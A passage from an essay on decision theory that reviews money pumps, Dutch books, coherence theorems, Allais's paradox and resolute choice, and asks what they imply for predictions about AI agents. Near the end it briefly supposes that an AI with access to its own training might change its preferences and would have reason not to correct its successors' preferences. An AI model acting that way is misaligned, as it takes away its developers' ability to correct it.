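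The scheme also looks unlikely to arise by chance, because an exploiter has to know the agent's cycle, announce the offers in the right order, and convince the agent that refusing one will bring on the next. If it does happen, the loss is hard to spot. The dean's original scheme left a record of trades that ended where they began, but this one leaves a record of one payment and no trades, much like that of someone who pays to close a negotiation for good reasons.

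Competition might shrink the losses further if rival exploiters bid down the price. Gustafsson discusses this suggestion and replies that each exploiter would make less profit but their victims would still lose money. However, smaller losses give people less reason to retrain an AI.

The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* observes that some people who use money pumps care little about actual exploitation. They treat hypothetical exploitation as a sign of an underlying inconsistency. To derive a prediction from this, they would also have to assume that capable AI will be free of such inconsistencies even where they cause no loss. The coherence argument was supposed to establish something close to that, so it can't assume it.

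### Paying to avoid information

The same design also works against some preferences that contain no cycle. *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* considers agents that would rather bet on known odds than on unknown ones. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. The agent prefers a $100 ticket on red from the known urn to the same ticket on the unknown urn, and the same holds for black.

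Suppose the agent is about to learn whether the two balls match. If they do, a red ticket on one urn wins exactly when a red ticket on the other does. If they don't, a red ticket on the known urn wins exactly when a black ticket on the unknown urn does. Elga and Gustafsson prove that, for at least one color, the agent would stop preferring the known urn whichever answer it got. If the known-urn ticket carried a small cost, the agent would then switch to the unknown urn. Because it foresees this switch and currently prefers the known urn, it pays a further small sum to avoid learning whether the balls match.

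The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that the agent ignores possibilities that new information rules out. An AI that gathers evidence will have many more chances to turn down free information than to bargain with the dean, so this kind of loss seems more likely to matter in practice. The loss still arises only when the information would change the agent's choice in this particular way. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that their argument would have to answer the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

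### An outcome the candidate could not secure

One of those objections is that the candidate never had the chance to keep the contract for free. They could refuse the first offer but could not make their later self refuse the other two. If a result counts as an alternative only when the agent can secure it from the start, then the best result available to the candidate cost $20.

Gustafsson agrees that paying is the sensible choice at the first offer. He criticizes the candidate's preferences because they prevent the candidate from relying on their later self. Someone who liked the full professorship best could refuse all three offers.

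The candidate pays partly because their preferences are cyclic and partly because they cannot settle their later choices in advance. An agent with the same preferences that could stick to a plan would keep the $20. In effect, the fee makes up for the candidate's inability to commit by ending the offers. Gustafsson stipulates that every plan in the problem is available, but a critic could reply that someone who is certain to accept the third offer cannot seriously intend to refuse it.

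Rabinowicz, who later helped to devise the pump, suggested in 2000 that the requirements of rationality apply to each action separately, not to a series of actions. His paper with Gustafsson leaves open whether exploitability shows that cyclic preferences are irrational. If an AI did lose money in this way, its developers could remove the cycle or give the AI a way to commit itself, and the loss alone would not let us predict which they would choose.

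### Later selves as fellow prisoners

Hedden (2012) raises a more general version of this doubt in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*. He argues that a person's options at any moment are only the decisions they can make then. A series of actions over time is not an option, so on his view nobody is irrational merely for failing to carry one out.

His clearest example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who will inherit $100,000 at the age of sixty. At twenty he is a leftist, and can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. He knows that by sixty he will be a rightist who wants to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both. Yet if he can't control at twenty what he will do at sixty, his best decision at twenty is to sign, and his best decision at sixty is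 to give to the right.

Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. That outcome does not show that either prisoner has irrational preferences. Hedden thinks the same holds when the two prisoners are one person at different times, and he extends this to cyclic preferences.

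Gustafsson answers that the prisoners want different things, while the candidate wants the same things throughout. The same answer applied to the married couple. The Upfront Money Pump also differs from a prisoner's dilemma in that a prisoner gains from betrayal whatever the other does, but the candidate pays only because of what they expect to do next. If they expected to refuse the other two offers, they would refuse the first.

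But Hedden's argument rests on his account of options, which could still be right even if the comparison fails. The candidate makes one decision, and it is the right one given what they expect. The $20 is needless only if the alternative is refusing three times in a row, and on Hedden's account three refusals are not a single option. He would therefore reject the Principle of Unexploitability, which evaluates whole plans. Samuel Fullhart, a philosopher at Princeton, gives this position some support by arguing that a theory can be consistent, guide action and serve as a basis for criticism even if it leads people to outcomes that are bad by its own standards.

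Hedden suggests that cyclic preferences may be irrational because preferring A to B requires more reason for A than for B, and there cannot be more reason for A than for B, for B than for C, and for C than for A. If that is the fault, it has nothing to do with losing money, and penalizing losses would not reliably remove it.

### Self-regulation

*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) defends cyclic preferences with a rule called self-regulation, which lets the agent avoid the payment. The agent considers which results it would be willing to pick if it could choose directly among all of them. Where possible, it then avoids any option that could lead, through reasonable later choices, to a result it would not pick in that direct choice. The candidate might pick any of the three contracts for free, since each beats one of the others. They would not pick the full professorship at a price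 of $20, because the free version is better and beats everything the $20 version beats, and so they refuse to pay.

They would then accept the associate professorship, because refusing it would lead to the assistant professorship. Self-regulation prevents the exploitation, so they keep their $20, but they end up with a contract they like less than the one they could have paid to keep.

Gustafsson's main reply is that the argument by contradiction still applies, so the self-regulating candidate acts irrationally in refusing. Ahmed responds that such an agent still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson dismisses this as irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational. He is right, but it is very relevant to forecasting what AIs will be like. An AI that followed Ahmed's rule would have cyclic preferences and make no needless payment here, so a process that penalized such payments would have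 nothing to correct.

Gustafsson also constructs a pump that self-regulation may not stop. In the dean's office example, the candidate starts with a free ticket in a draw that is equally likely to give them any of the three contracts. Before the draw, the dean promises to make no more offers if the candidate pays $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will wait for the result and then offer a swap for $40. Whichever contract the candidate draws, the swap would give them one they prefer by more than $40, so they would accept.

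| Result of the draw | If the candidate paid $20 first | If they refused and later swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full, $20 paid | Assistant, $40 paid |
| Associate | Associate, $20 paid | Full, $40 paid |
| Assistant | Assistant, $20 paid | Associate, $40 paid |

Either way, the candidate has an equal chance of each contract, and paying first costs $20 less. The free draw is better than both, but the candidate's own later choices would prevent them from getting it. Self-regulation forbids bad results only where the agent can avoid them, so it no longer rules out the payment. The candidate therefore pays $20 for a draw they could have had for free.

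This reply depends on what the candidate compares the swaps with. Under self-regulation, the candidate considers only the results still available once the draw is over, so each swap looks like an improvement. A candidate who still judged their choices by the plans they had at the start could refuse the swaps, but sticking to a plan goes beyond Ahmed's rule. The scheme is also harder to set up, because the exploiter now needs a lottery over exactly the options in the agent's cycle and a set of swaps announced in advance. Each precaution the agent takes makes the necessary scheme more elaborate and an AI less likely to encounter it.

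## Bets that together lose money whatever happens

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. A bookmaker sells one ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. The agent thinks $0.60 is a fair price for each, so it buys both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

A Dutch book is a set of bets like these, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Unlike the candidate in the dean's office, this agent has no cycle in its preferences. It prefers more money to less, and it loses money because its beliefs are inconsistent with each other.

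### The theorem and its converse

The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it briefly in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who built a theory of probability on it in 1937. Probabilities obey three rules: none is below zero, a logical truth has probability 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Rain and no rain exclude each other and one of them must happen, so the agent's two numbers should add up to 1.

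According to the Dutch book theorem, if the prices at which an agent will buy or sell $1 tickets break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives a short proof for each rule in *Dutch Book Arguments*. For addition, suppose that P and Q cannot both be true, and that the agent prices a ticket on P at p, a ticket on Q at q, and a ticket on "P or Q" at r. If r is greater than p + q, a bookmaker sells the agent the combined ticket and buys the two separate ones from it. The agent loses r − (p + q) whatever happens, because the combined ticket pays exactly when one of the separate tickets does. If r is less than p + q, the bookmaker reverses every trade.

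The trades can also be repeated. Skyrms's *Coherence* (1987) describes a bookie who puts a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and one ounce on the same contract for Molly, but four ounces on a contract that pays if either horse wins. A customer with two ounces can buy the first two contracts, sell the bookie the third for four ounces, and start again with twice as much gold.

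Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs this second theorem because, as Hájek points out, a bad outcome for people who break a rule is no reason to obey it if people who obey it suffer the same outcome.

Both theorems concern prices, and getting from beliefs to prices requires a further assumption. The agent valued the rain ticket by multiplying $1 by 0.6. Pruss (2014) points out that an agent with inconsistent probabilities could instead weigh the possible gain and loss from buying. It gains $0.40 if it rains and loses $0.60 if it doesn't, and it gives each outcome a probability of 0.6, so the purchase is worth 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12 and it refuses. An agent that chooses this way would pay at most $0.50 for either ticket, just like someone who gives rain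 and no rain 0.5 each, and the bookmaker could not exploit it. An AI could therefore store inconsistent probabilities and still bet as if they were consistent. This barely weakens the coherence argument, whose conclusion is only about how agents act, but it means that a Dutch book is evidence about an agent's whole way of choosing, not just its beliefs.

### Changing one's mind in the wrong way

The three rules apply to beliefs held at one time. The usual rule for changing beliefs is conditionalization. When an agent learns E and nothing else, its new probability for A should be its old probability for A and E together, divided by its old probability for E. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents who plan to update in any other way.

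*Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (Christensen 1996) gives the example of a diner going to a department dinner. The diner thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the chair has booked a Thai restaurant, and a 0.9 chance of enjoying the meal if so. But if the diner learns that the restaurant is Thai, their rule for changing beliefs raises the probability of enjoyment only to 0.8. A bookmaker who knows this rule offers two bets immediately and a third only after the diner learns where the dinner is.

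| What happens | Bet 1, made at the start | Bet 2, made at the start | Bet 3, made after learning the restaurant is Thai | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another restaurant | no result | −$5 | no offer | −$5 |
| Thai, and the diner enjoys it | +$10 | +$5 | −$20 | −$5 |
| Thai, and the diner doesn't | −$90 | +$5 | +$80 | −$5 |

The diner thinks each bet is fair when it is offered. For instance, a 0.9 chance of gaining $10 balances a 0.1 chance of losing $90, and a 0.8 chance of losing $20 balances a 0.2 chance of gaining $80.

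This version needs more assumptions than the one about rain. Bas van Fraassen observed that the bookmaker can be sure of a profit only if the diner has settled on the deviant rule beforehand. If the diner changes their mind without a plan, the bookmaker can't tell which bets to offer at the start. The pieces of evidence that the agent might receive must also be mutually exclusive. Gallow showed in 2019 that when they overlap, a bookmaker can exploit even an agent that follows conditionalization.

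Patrick Maher, developing an idea of Isaac Levi's, objected that an agent would foresee the third bet and refuse the first two. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, denied that the original argument contained a formal mistake and showed how a bookmaker could still make such an agent lose. Christensen suggested that if the diner regards 0.8 as the reasonable probability to have after learning that the restaurant is Thai, they should already accept the third bet on the condition that the restaurant is Thai. The bookmaker can then offer all three bets together, so Maher's objection about foresight no longer applies.

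### A danger or a symptom

Taken literally, the argument is a warning about a danger that agents can easily avoid. The agent that has bought the rain ticket can notice that the pair would cost $1.20 and pay $1, and decline the second ticket without changing its beliefs. Most people never meet a bookmaker who knows their probabilities and wants to exploit them. Hájek compares the warning to advising people not to visit Venice because only those who go risk a painful death there.

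An agent that has to publish prices and let others choose which side of each bet to take does risk a guaranteed loss. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, grants that if such an agent must bet against profit-maximizing opponents, it should post prices that obey the rules of probability. An AI that makes a market in some commodity would be in that position, but most AI systems would not.

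An agent can also lose more from bets that aren't certain to lose. Suppose a second agent has consistent probabilities, 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain, and keeps them throughout a dry summer. Each day it buys a rain ticket for $0.90 and loses all of it. No one can make a Dutch book against this agent, yet it loses more than four times as much per day as the agent with inconsistent beliefs. Anyone who selects AI systems by their results would want to remove the second agent first.

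Hájek found a further problem with the literal reading. The agent considers $0.60 a fair price for each ticket, so it is as willing to sell as to buy. If it sells both tickets, it collects $1.20, pays out $1, and gains $0.20 whatever the weather. He calls this a Czech book. Any set of bets that guarantees such an agent a loss guarantees it a gain when reversed. So if the possible loss is a reason to have consistent beliefs, the possible gain seems an equally good reason to have inconsistent ones.

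Hájek's own solution is to suppose that agents accept bets they consider favorable as well as those they consider exactly fair. An agent that gives rain and no rain 0.5 each would then sell both tickets at $0.60 each, making the same certain gain as the inconsistent agent, but would never buy both at that price. The gain is therefore no longer an advantage of being inconsistent, and only the inconsistent agent is open to the loss. This seems to answer the symmetry completely, though the loss is as easy to avoid as before.

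Ramsey seems to have objected to the inconsistency itself. He wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on how their options were presented, and he called that absurd before he mentioned any loss. Skyrms reads the cunning bettor as a "dramatic device" and the Dutch book as a symptom of a deeper inconsistency. Together, the two weather tickets are equivalent to a dollar, but the agent values that dollar at $1 when offered it directly and at $1.20 when offered it as two tickets. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this divided-mind inconsistency. To profit from it, the bookmaker only has to sell the agent something at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one. An agent that refuses to bet avoids the loss but still has both valuations.

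Christensen agrees that the loss is a symptom but objects that Skyrms and Armendt place the defect in the agent's preferences. He imagines a creature with beliefs but no preferences. If it were more confident of P than of "P or Q", something would surely still be wrong with it. He proposes that a degree of belief sanctions certain odds as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the believer would ever bet. If a set of beliefs sanctions bets that together are bound to lose, the beliefs themselves are defective. Vineberg doubts that this account avoids relying on preferences, because a bet is fair or unfair only relative to what someone values.

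She also describes a violation that involves no double valuation. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may give it a probability of 0.9. A strict version of the rules requires mathematical truths to have probability 1, so a bookmaker can buy a ticket on the theorem from this person for $0.90 and collect $1. But the person has put only one price on the claim, which may be the most sensible price given what they know. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, offers a stricter test, on which an agent is incoherent only if it would accept bets that together lose money under every interpretation of the claims. The rain agent is incoherent by this test, because its bets on "it will rain" and "it will not rain" together lose money whatever "rain" means.

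Reading the sure loss as a symptom better explains what is wrong with the rain agent, and it avoids the objection that no bookmaker is likely to turn up. But a forecast about AI has to rely on the literal reading, for the same reason it could not rely on the dean's merely possible schemes.

### The value of two bets together

Even the literal reading assumes that a person's prices for single bets add up to their price for all the bets together. Hájek calls this assumption the package principle, and every Dutch book with more than one bet relies on it. But a person can violate it without making a mistake. In Vineberg's example, someone with $4 needs $2 for the bus. They might gladly stake $2 on either of two bets but refuse to make both, because losing both would mean walking home.

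Skyrms replies that the payoffs should be in utility, so that each one already includes the difference between riding and walking. This repairs the argument about belief, but it helps less in deriving expected-utility maximization from avoidable losses, because the standard way to measure utility assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy axioms like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Hájek notes that the Dutch book may then be superfluous, since anyone who grants those axioms can get probabilities from a representation theorem without mentioning bets.

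Consistent probabilities also don't guarantee consistent preferences. The candidate in the dean's office could have flawless beliefs about the weather and everything else and still pay $60 to get back the contract they started with.

### The theorems behind the word "coherence"

If Dutch books do not show that agents must maximize expected utility, an argument for that conclusion needs another theorem. Thornley reviewed the results that writers on AI safety had cited as coherence theorems and found none showing that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that brings a needless loss.

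| Theorem | Starting point | Result | Is a needless loss part of the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over gambles with known probabilities, satisfying the four axioms | A utility function | No |
| Savage | Preferences satisfying a different set of axioms, with no probabilities given | Probabilities and a utility function | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences among propositions, satisfying further axioms | Probabilities and utilities | No |
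| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfying certain axioms | The degrees of belief behave like probabilities | No |
| Dutch book | Betting prices that match beliefs | Prices that break the rules allow a certain loss | Yes, but only for beliefs |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy that is not dominated maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | Yes |

The complete class theorem comes closest. It derives probabilities from avoidable losses. For example, an agent may either pass or pay $1 to call a coin toss and receive $3 if it is right.

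| Choice | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Call heads | +$2 | −$1 |
| Call tails | −$1 | +$2 |
| Pass | $0 | $0 |

Neither call dominates passing, because either could lose a dollar. But if the agent can pick its call at random, with equal chances, it averages $0.50 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which beats passing. The choices that are not dominated are the two calls and random mixtures of them. Calling heads has the highest expected value if the probability of heads is at least 0.5, calling tails if it is at most 0.5, and a mixture if it is exactly 0.5. So each of these choices is best for some probability of heads, while passing is not best for any.

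The example assumes that the agent can randomize, that it cares about its average winnings, and that every result has a number. If the agent could not say whether +$2 was better or worse than some other prize, we could not fill in the table or begin the argument. The theorem takes an agent that already has the utilities of an expected-utility maximizer and adds the probabilities, so it cannot show that an agent without complete and transitive preferences will suffer a loss.

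### What is left once the wording is settled

Several readers replied that Thornley was arguing against his own definition of "coherence theorem". In the pizza essay, Yudkowsky used the term for any result on which agents that avoid some kind of self-defeating behavior can be viewed as having some kind of consistency. The Dutch book and complete class theorems meet that definition. Thornley accepts this usage, but the first premise of the coherence argument then needs a theorem that covers every agent that fails to maximize expected utility, not just the existence of coherence theorems.

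Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the omission was minor. He argued that any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its conditions, and that readers should expect this. He also offered a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no series of moves that ends where it began costs it money overall. If the agent would pay to move from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it only rules out cycles. As Shah himself pointed out, the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move.

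Thornley has the better case on the wording. Completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms that the coherence argument is supposed to establish, so a summary that leaves them out omits half of what needs proof. But an argument can combine several results, and Yudkowsky's reply to Thornley does that. Charging the agent a penny for each trade around a cycle is meant to establish transitivity. If the agent can't rank two goods, an exploiter swaps them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle, and the agent supposedly has no reason to object. The reply relies on the complete class theorem for the rest of the proof.

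The weak step in this argument is the swap. Thornley answers that an agent with such gaps in its preferences can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, which would prevent the exploitation. If he is right, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity are weakened too, because they all assume complete preferences. Shah and Thornley agree about what the complete class theorem implies for agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. They also agree that theorems of this kind cannot make the case for AI risk on their own, and Shah adds that one must argue separately that AI systems will be goal-directed.

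## Paying for certainty, and the reply that agents can stick to plans

An agent can fail to maximize expected utility even if it ranks every option, has no cycles in its preferences and holds beliefs that no bookmaker could exploit. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953, with prizes in francs. In the dollar version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the number determines what each of four gambles pays.

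| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Near-sure million | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the sure million when choosing between the top two options, but the 10% chance of $5 million when choosing between the bottom two. They do this because a 1% risk of getting nothing matters much more to someone who could have a million for certain than to someone who will probably get nothing anyway.

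But this pair of choices violates independence, the axiom that mixing the same chance of the same third thing into two options doesn't change which one an agent prefers. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under both of the top gambles and nothing under both of the bottom ones, so they give no reason to prefer either gamble in a pair. On tickets 1 to 11, both pairs offer the same choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If an agent satisfies independence and prefers one of these to the other, it will choose the gamble that offers it in both pairs.

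No assignment of utilities is consistent with both choices. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million utility a, and $5 million utility b. Choosing the sure million requires a > 0.89a + 0.10b, which simplifies to 0.11a > 0.10b. Choosing the 10% chance of $5 million requires 0.10b > 0.11a.

People who choose this way may care about disappointment as well as money. But *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, points out that an agent who cares only about money could also have these preferences, and that they would not be obviously irrational. The agent in the rest of this example cares only about money.

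### A fee to avoid one's own later choice

Suppose the agent also prefers $1 million for sure to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. It owns the 10% chance of $5 million, so it wins if the number is between 2 and 11. The organizers will first announce whether the number is above 11, and reveal the exact number later. A broker who knows the agent's preferences tells it that he will offer to swap its gamble for $1 million if the number is 11 or lower. He will drop this plan if the agent pays him $100 now.

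| Ticket | Pay nothing, refuse the swap | Pay $100 now | Pay nothing, accept the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | −$100 | $1 million |
| 2–11 | $5 million | $5 million − $100 | $1 million |
| 12–100 | $0 | −$100 | $0 |

An agent with foresight considers the later offer first. If it hears that the number is 11 or lower, its gamble has become a 10/11 chance of $5 million. It prefers a sure million to that, so it would accept the swap. Not paying would therefore give it an 11% chance of $1 million. It prefers a 10% chance of $5 million, even after paying $100, so it pays. Whatever the number turns out to be, it ends up with $100 less than if it had refused both offers.

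This is the Independence Money Pump from *Money-Pump Arguments*, with Allais's prizes filled in. As in the Upfront Money Pump, the dealings end once the agent pays, so the argument does not depend on what the agent expects it would do after a mistake.

Short-sighted agents avoid this fee but can lose money in another way. Suppose one starts with the 11% chance of $1 million. It will pay $100 to swap that for the 10% chance of $5 million. If the number then turns out to be 11 or lower, it will pay another $100 to swap its gamble for a sure million. It ends up with what its original gamble would have paid, minus the $100 or $200 it spent on swaps. The broker can repeat this with every new lottery.

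Neither scheme depends on a rare kind of agent. A mirror image of the first scheme works on an agent that prefers the 10/11 chance of $5 million to a sure million. The agent owns the sure million and foresees that if the number is 11 or lower, it will swap its million for the 10/11 chance. That would turn its sure million into the near-sure one, which it likes less, so it pays $100 to stop the broker from making the offer.

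Gustafsson also describes a pump that works whichever of the two the agent prefers. A coin toss will give the agent either the near-sure million or the 11% chance of $1 million, the gamble it likes less in each pair. After the toss, the broker will offer to exchange that gamble for the one it prefers in the same pair, for $200, and the agent would accept in either case. But before the toss, the agent has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and the exchanges wouldn't change those chances, so it pays $100 to prevent them.

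### The case for keeping to the plan

The dean's candidate had no favorite contract, because for each one there was another they preferred. The agent with Allais's preferences does have a favorite plan at the start, which is to refuse both offers. It pays only because it expects to accept the swap later.

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that agents can escape such traps by resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan they have adopted even when they would otherwise choose differently. A resolute agent keeps its $100, refuses the swap, and ends up with more money on every ticket than an agent with the same preferences that pays the fee. It can do this without becoming an expected-utility maximizer.

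But when the organizers announce a number of 11 or lower, why should the agent refuse a million dollars that it would accept from anyone else? The economist Mark Machina answered that the agent chose a whole gamble, including an 89% risk of getting nothing, and has already run that risk. In a passage that Thoma quotes, he describes such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. On this view, the swap would turn a 10% chance of $5 million into an 11% chance of $1 million, which the agent still likes less.

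In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. The coin comes up for Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give the treat to her. If only the options still open to her mattered, she should be as indifferent as she was before. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat by a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. This explains the example well, but it also means the example gives little reason to think that options no longer open matter to an agent that cares only about money, for which a million dollars is the same outcome however it arrives.

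In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends preferences like Allais's with a rule called risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two possible results, its value is u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)), where p is the probability of the better result and r is a function that describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Her example of a cautious agent, Rhoda, has r(p) = p². A coin toss for 100 units of utility or nothing has an expected utility of 50, but it is worth only 25 to Rhoda.

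Suppose Rhoda gives $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. The near-sure million is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901 to her, slightly less than the sure million. She prefers a 10% chance of $5 million, worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, to an 11% chance of $1 million, worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. So she makes both of Allais's choices by applying one rule consistently. She also values the 10/11 chance of $5 million at about 1.65, well above a sure million, so the broker would have to use the mirror-image scheme on her.

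The philosopher Rachael Briggs objected that Rhoda would turn down free information even if it came with a small bonus, because she foresees that the information would lead her to choose a gamble she now likes less. Rhoda could have taken the bonus and then chosen the gamble she now prefers, so she seems to have picked a plan that is worse whatever happens.

Buchak replies that the answer depends on what an agent is. If Rhoda is a series of selves who each make their own decisions, none can carry out the better plan alone, and the result, like that of Hedden's prisoners, is unfortunate but not irrational. If Rhoda is a single agent extended over time, she can choose the whole plan, keep to it and lose nothing. Buchak does not decide between these views. She argues that critics must assume both that the agent cannot commit itself and that it is at fault for not following the plan, and she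 sees no good reason to hold both. But she agrees that it is irrational to make a plan without considering whether one will carry it out.

Gustafsson replies to Hedden that one person's successive selves want the same thing and so ought to be able to coordinate. This reply is weaker here because Rhoda's later self knows more than her earlier self, so although they have the same tastes, they are choosing between different gambles.

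The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou goes further toward evaluating whole plans. She thinks rationality directly constrains series of choices, and that, barring surprises, an agent should not end up in a worse category of result than it could have reached. Thoma calls this revisionary, since many decision theorists think every requirement of rationality applies at a single time.

### Only what the agent can still reach

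The main argument against resolute choice is the principle that only the options an agent can still reach bear on what it should do now, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. When the broker offers the swap, the agent has already escaped the 89% chance of nothing and can have either a million dollars or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the agent would accept the million from a stranger who offered the same choice without any earlier gamble, the principle implies that it should accept it from the broker too.

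The economist Peter Hammond had already used a stronger requirement in 1988 to argue for expected utility. He thought a rational agent should end up with the same gamble whether it makes its choices one at a time or settles them all in advance. He also required the foresight that backward induction provides. Given some technical assumptions, only an expected-utility maximizer can always meet both requirements. An agent with Allais's preferences and foresight fails the first, because it would accept the swap later but would rule it out if it could decide in advance.

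Thoma objects that the two requirements are attractive only on different views of what the agent is trying to achieve. If the agent aims at each moment to get the gamble it likes best among those still open, it should accept the swap, even though it would have ruled this out earlier. If it still aims to do well by its preferences over the original gambles, it should refuse the swap, and it has no reason to choose as foresight requires. Nobody has given a reason why the agent should satisfy both requirements at once.

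Thoma considers a third view, on which the agent cares only about final outcomes and gambles are just ways of getting them. This view most easily explains what is wrong with paying the $100, since the agent would have more money on every ticket if it refused both offers. But on this view the agent's preference for certainty is only a policy for getting money, not an aim it would go against by refusing the swap. She concludes that the agent can keep its preferences and avoid the fee.

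One might try to avoid this by counting preferences over gambles as aims in their own right. But Thoma argues that even a sure loss may then be acceptable. Someone who valued certainty enough for its own sake could reasonably prefer a guaranteed result to a gamble that pays more whatever happens, and it would be hard to explain why paying $100 for nothing is a mistake.

This is a serious problem for the argument from exploitation to independence. Decision-Tree Separability, the principle about what the agent can still reach, is very close to independence applied to choices made over time. Independence requires the agent to disregard the 89% of tickets that pay the same either way, and Decision-Tree Separability requires it to disregard those tickets once the organizers have ruled them out. People who think the tickets matter before the announcement will probably think they matter afterwards.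 So the broker's scheme gives them less reason to change their minds than the dean's schemes give someone with cyclic preferences.

### Four ways to keep a plan

Gustafsson responds to resolute choice by asking how it would work in detail. He thinks none of the possible methods rescues the agent. For predictions about AI, it matters more whether a machine could use these methods.

The agent could refuse the million while still preferring it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the agent's preferences are supposed to reflect everything it cares about, and at that moment it prefers the million. The philosopher David Gauthier defended such refusals, arguing that keeping to the plan is still better than what the agent would have faced without one. Michael Bratman replied that this comparison is no longer relevant, because the agent now has to choose between the plan and a million dollars.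 Bratman seems right if the agent prefers the million all things considered, but Machina would deny that it does.

An AI that sticks to its plans would be easy to build. A program can work out a complete plan at the start, including what to do after each announcement, and then carry it out without reconsidering. Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose, so it isn't clear that such a program acts against its preferences, since it is disposed to take a sure million when it has no plan and to refuse it when it has one. But when something happens that the plan doesn't cover, a program that keeps to the plan regardless will sometimes miss a better option that it could not have anticipated.

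Alternatively, adopting the plan could change the agent's preferences so that it no longer wants the million. Gustafsson replies, as he did for the dean's candidate, that an agent that has to abandon its preferences has conceded the argument, and that an exploiter could make the penalty for revising them too high.

His point about conceding is less convincing here than it was for cyclic preferences. The agent only needs to reverse its preference between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and it can do that while still making both of Allais's choices, so it still violates independence. It would then be vulnerable to the mirror-image scheme, but it might deal with that in the same way if it arose.

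Developers can change an AI's preferences by retraining it, and an AI with access to its own training might change them itself, though Bales is not convinced that we should expect this. He also points out that an AI has a reason not to correct its successors' preferences, because the corrected successors would spend resources on results that the AI doesn't want. His example is an AI with cyclic preferences, but the same worry applies to an AI that likes certainty and is designing a successor that doesn't.

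A third method is to make the swap impossible. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This is not irrational if the rope is available. Gustafsson objects that merely deciding on a plan does not remove an agent's ability to abandon it, and that a real means of binding oneself, like the rope, is an extra option missing from the original problem. As with revising preferences, an exploiter could also make this option expensive.

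People rarely have a way to bind themselves to a plan like this, but software often does. An AI's operator could block it from accepting certain offers, require a second program to approve every trade, or put the gamble in an account that stays locked until the organizers reveal the number. The $100 fee buys the same kind of protection, since the AI gets only the broker's promise not to make the offer. An AI that can lock the account for a few cents has no reason to pay $100, and an AI that lost money this way could acquire the lock without changing its preferences.

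The last way for an agent to stick to its plan is to care about keeping it. A million dollars won by breaking the plan would then be a different outcome from a million dollars won in another way, and the agent could prefer the gamble to the first outcome. Gustafsson replies that this is an odd thing to care about for its own sake. Once the reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed, having adopted it gives the agent no reason to continue. He is also unsympathetic to an agent that hates being exploited. If the agent knows that it won't refuse the later offers, it has already lost the chance to keep everything for free, and it should treat that chance as a sunk cost.

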